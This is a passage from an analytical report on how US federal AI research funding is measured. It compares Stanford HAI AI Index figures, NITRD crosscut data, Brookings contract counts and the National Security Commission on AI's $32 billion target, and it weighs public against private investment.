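| 2026 | $20.4 billion | 2013–24 | Public spending on AI | Obligations after AI first appears in an award | – |

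The table lists $1.79 billion for two unrelated things, so an AI Index figure is of little use without its year and source.

### Where the "nondefense" label holds

The label is correct in the 2022 and 2023 editions. The 2023 edition lists $1.75 billion for FY2021, $1.73 billion for FY2022 and a request of $1.84 billion for FY2023. These figures match NITRD's civilian totals, including the crosscut.

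The 2024 edition drops the word "nondefense", and its chart changes measure partway through. The bars up to FY2022 cover civilian funding. The FY2023 and FY2024 bars cover core AI funding for all agencies, including DOD and DARPA, and exclude all crosscut funding. The edition's agency figures show this change. They add up to $1,787.6 million for FY2023, of which $641.8 million is defense, and to $1,872.4 million for the FY2024 request, which equals NITRD's core AI request. For FY2022 they add up to $1.84 billion, but the bar is $1.73 billion.

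Stanford HAI concluded from the chart that federal AI research funding had more than tripled since FY2018. But the chart's FY2018 figure, $0.56 billion, covers only civilian core AI, because no crosscut exists for that year. Civilian core AI funding was about $1.15 billion in FY2023, so funding roughly doubled on a consistent measure. The chart's $1.79 billion for FY2023 also understates that year's spending, because NITRD's actual total, including the crosscut, is $3.1 billion before supplemental funds.

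Some amounts labeled "enacted" in the AI Index charts are actual spending. These include the $1.43 billion for FY2020, a year for which NITRD (2021) gave actual spending, and the $1.75 billion for FY2021. The "slight decline" that Stanford HAI reported for FY2022 comes from comparing that year's enacted $1.73 billion with the actual amount for FY2021. IEEE Spectrum, covering the same edition, reported a 13.1 percent rise, which comes from comparing the $1.73 billion with the $1.53 billion enacted for FY2021. The second comparison is better because both amounts are enacted.

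The AI Index also published DOD's own count of its budget requests for AI research, development, test and evaluation, which rose from $1.1 billion for FY2023 to $1.8 billion for FY2024. The FY2024 request is about three times the $596.1 million for core defense AI in that year's NITRD request, so DOD evidently counts work it does not report to NITRD as core AI. Adding the $1.8 billion to the 2024 edition's NITRD figure would count some defense research twice.

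MeriTalk, a trade publication, took the 2023 AI Index to mean that civilian agencies had outspent DOD on AI. That conclusion depends on which count of defense spending one uses. For FY2022, the 2022 edition gave a DOD figure of $874 million and a Bloomberg Government figure of $10.0 billion, which came from searching the defense budget for AI keywords. Bloomberg's list of the largest AI programs included $254 million for technology to counter weapons of mass destruction and $96 million for supercomputing. Those programs use AI, but few people would count all of that money as AI research.

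### How the award counts work

Stanford HAI said it changed its approach in 2025 because budget allocations don't always turn into spending and AI money often sits inside broader programs. Counting awards helps with the first problem because it records obligations, the legal commitments an agency makes when it signs a grant or contract. But it can't separate the AI part of a mixed project, which NITRD's crosscut tries to do.

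For the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI's team compiled a dictionary of AI terms and searched for them in the descriptions of contracts and grants in USAspending, the government's public spending database. Software scored the matches for relevance, and people checked the low-scoring ones and all the high-value contracts. The database is incomplete. According to a Government Accountability Office study cited in the edition, 49 agencies with more than $5 billion in net outlays in FY2022 did not report to it.

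The 2026 AI Index adds other transaction agreements (OTAs), which are flexible awards outside the normal contracting rules. Stanford HAI also now counts only the obligations made after AI first appears in an award. If an agency signs a five-year data contract and adds a machine learning task in year four, the new method excludes the obligations from the first three years and counts all of them from year four on, however small the task is.

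The new method cuts the total for 2013 to 2023 from about $25 billion in contracts and grants in the 2025 edition to $14.6 billion in the 2026 edition, even with OTAs added. Almost all of the cut falls on the years before 2023. Between editions, the average grant fell from $1.07 million to $0.71 million while the median rose from about $248,000 to $304,000, as one would expect if the new method mainly removed money from large, old awards. The new method also makes growth look faster, with annual awards rising about 60-fold from 2013 to 2023, compared with about 19-fold by the old method.

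The year 2023 has three counts:

| Count for 2023 ($ billions) | Contracts | Grants | OTAs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govini, in the 2024 edition | 1.68 | 1.58 | 0.06 | 3.3 |
| 2025 edition | 0.83 | 4.49 | – | 5.3 |
| 2026 edition | 0.64 | 4.02 | 0.21 | 4.9 |

Govini found slightly more contract money than grant money, while Stanford HAI found five or six times as much in grants as in contracts. Whether the government appears mainly to buy AI or to fund research on it therefore depends on who did the search, and figures from different rows should not be combined into a trend.

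### The 2024 award count against NITRD

The 2026 AI Index lists $5.05 billion in grants, $0.69 billion in contracts and $0.12 billion in OTAs for 2024. These add up to about $5.9 billion, compared with NITRD's actual figure of $3.9 billion. The table multiplies the AI Index's dollar totals by its percentage shares for each agency and compares the results with the agency figures in NITRD's FY2026 supplement. A dash means that the AI Index gives no separate share for that agency and includes its money under "all others".

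| Department ($ millions) | Grants | Contracts and OTAs | AI Index, 2024 | NITRD, FY2024 actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 2,100 | 30 | 2,130 | 1,505 |
| NSF | 1,900 | – | 1,900 | 825 |
| Defense, with DARPA | 110 | 600 | 710 | 806 |
| Energy, with NNSA | 310 | – | 310 | 468 |
| Commerce | 270 | – | 270 | 67 |
| Agriculture | 170 | – | 170 | 109 |
| Treasury | – | 60 | 60 | 1 |
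| Veterans Affairs | – | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| All others | – | – | 270 | 85 |
| Total | 5,050 | 810 | 5,860 | 3,911 |

The HHS figure covers the whole department, so it is best compared with the $1,505 million that all HHS agencies reported to NITRD rather than the $1,270 million from NIH alone.

NSF and HHS account for most of the gap, and both fund research mainly through grants. The most likely reason is that the AI Index counts the full value of every grant that matches its search. Its total for NSF awards equals 94 percent of what the agency reported to NITRD for all computing research, and NSF classed only 41 percent of that amount as AI. Counting computing grants at full value can hardly explain such a high total on its own, so the search probably also picks up grants in biology, engineering or education that use machine learning and that NSF doesn't report to NITRD.

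At the Energy Department the difference is reversed. Much of its research takes place in national laboratories, which contractors run under very large general agreements, and a search for AI terms in award descriptions would easily miss the AI work done there. Research by the government's own staff involves no award, which probably lowers the defense figure too, since the military services have their own laboratories.

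The two defense totals are fairly close, but one can't be used to check the other, because most of the $710 million is contracts, which can pay for software and services as well as research. The difference between contract and research spending is clearest at Treasury, which had about $60 million in contracts and $1.4 million in research.

A difference in reporting periods may add a little to the gap. NITRD's fiscal year ended in September 2024, and the AI Index does not say whether its years are fiscal or calendar.

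### What a count of contracts leaves out

Brookings counted only contracts, and only those with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. It found 1,743 with effective dates from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion on them, about 8 percent of their potential value of $91.8 billion. Potential value is the most the government could end up paying if it used every option and placed every order.

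DOD holds 98.9 percent of the potential contract value. Brookings incorrectly describes this as DOD's share of "federal AI spend", although the figure excludes grants. HHS has $138 million in potential contract value over two and a half years, but the AI Index finds about $2.1 billion in HHS grants in 2024 alone. Contract data capture very little of the funding from the agencies that support most civilian AI research, so they cannot be used to test NITRD's finding that defense has about a fifth of the research money.

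The growth rates are also unreliable. Brookings reports that obligations rose 966 percent between its 2024 and 2026 reviews, but the first covers about 20 months and the second about 30. It also lists 657 DOD contracts for the 2024 review, which had only 489 contracts in total, so some of the 2024 figures seem to come from the earlier review. The obligated amount shows that agencies now buy much more AI than they did, but it has little other use.

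### Twelve years of awards against one year of investment

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index describes US public investment in AI as modest next to private spending, comparing $20.4 billion in federal awards with $285.9 billion in US private investment "in 2025 alone". The wording is accurate, but the resulting 14-to-1 ratio compares twelve years of federal awards with one year of private investment.

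Matching the periods widens the gap. The edition's award data stop at 2024, when the total was about $5.9 billion. If awards were the same in 2025, private investment that year was about 49 times as large. If awards grew by 20 percent, as they did in 2024, it was about 41 times as large. It was 68 times NITRD's FY2025 estimate of $4.2 billion.

Even 68 to 1 isn't a ratio of private to public research, because the AI Index counts private investment as money that investors put into AI companies. A company can spend that money on research, but also on salespeople, office leases or computing power to serve its customers, and may not spend it for years. The figure also leaves out research that established firms such as Google or Microsoft pay for from their own revenue. So it overstates private research in one way and understates it in another, and the data don't show which error is larger.

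Better comparators exist, though each takes some work:

- **Official surveys of business research.** The federal survey of business R&D, which NSF's statistics center runs with the Census Bureau, asks companies about their AI research. The right line is research that companies pay for themselves, because research they do under federal contract may already be in the federal figure.
- **Company accounts.** Public companies report what they spend on R&D each year. The amount covers all their products, so it is an upper limit on their AI research, and much of it goes to product development rather than the kind of work NSF funds.

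Data center construction should be counted separately from research. Companies record it as capital spending, and part of the cost later appears in their research spending as depreciation on the machines that researchers use. Adding capital spending to research spending would count that part twice. Federal spending is hard to split this way, since Brookings could not determine how much federal contract money goes toward data centers. Brookings also quotes a projection of $2.52 trillion in worldwide AI spending in 2026, but that figure is not a measure of research.

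### The $32 billion target

The best-known benchmark for public spending comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created. Its 2021 final report called for federal funding of nondefense AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in FY2026. The comparable NITRD figure is therefore the civilian total, not the total for all agencies.

Annual doubling implied about $4 billion in FY2023, $8 billion in FY2024 and $16 billion in FY2025. Civilian agencies reported $2.5 billion, $3.1 billion and an estimated $3.3 billion for those years. The FY2026 request of $2.2 billion is 7 percent of that year's $32 billion target. Counting methods can't explain a shortfall of that size, because even the AI Index's broader count of awards, which includes defense, was under $6 billion in 2024.

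Supporters of a large increase often cite competition with China. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2024), a policy group that grew out of the commission, credits the US lead to firms such as OpenAI and Google but warns that the Chinese government is closing the gap with public research money, subsidized computing and data for private companies. That is a reason to compare US and Chinese public spending, but not a reason for federal research spending to keep pace with American private investment, which already helps the US compete.

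*Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for public funding of AI research that firms neglect. Early-stage research can benefit the public far more than it benefits the company that pays for it, so companies do too little of it. CSIS's examples are cybersecurity, privacy and interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally). It accepts that the commission's target may no longer be feasible while research budgets are shrinking, but says public money is still urgently needed. The administration takes a similar view of the purpose of federal funding, if not of the amount. NITRD describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments".

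The argument from neglect is stronger because it identifies work that private investors won't fund. It also makes the ratio of public to private spending largely irrelevant. If firms underfund interpretability, another $100 billion of investment in chatbot companies doesn't mean that the government should spend more on it, and may mean that it should spend less if some of that money goes to interpretability. The case for federal funding depends on how much the neglected work needs and how much it gets. NITRD's tables don't show this, since they divide AI money by agency and computing field and have no line for interpretability. Even at the commission's target of $32 billion a year, federal civilian research would have been about a ninth of what investors put into US AI companies in 2025.
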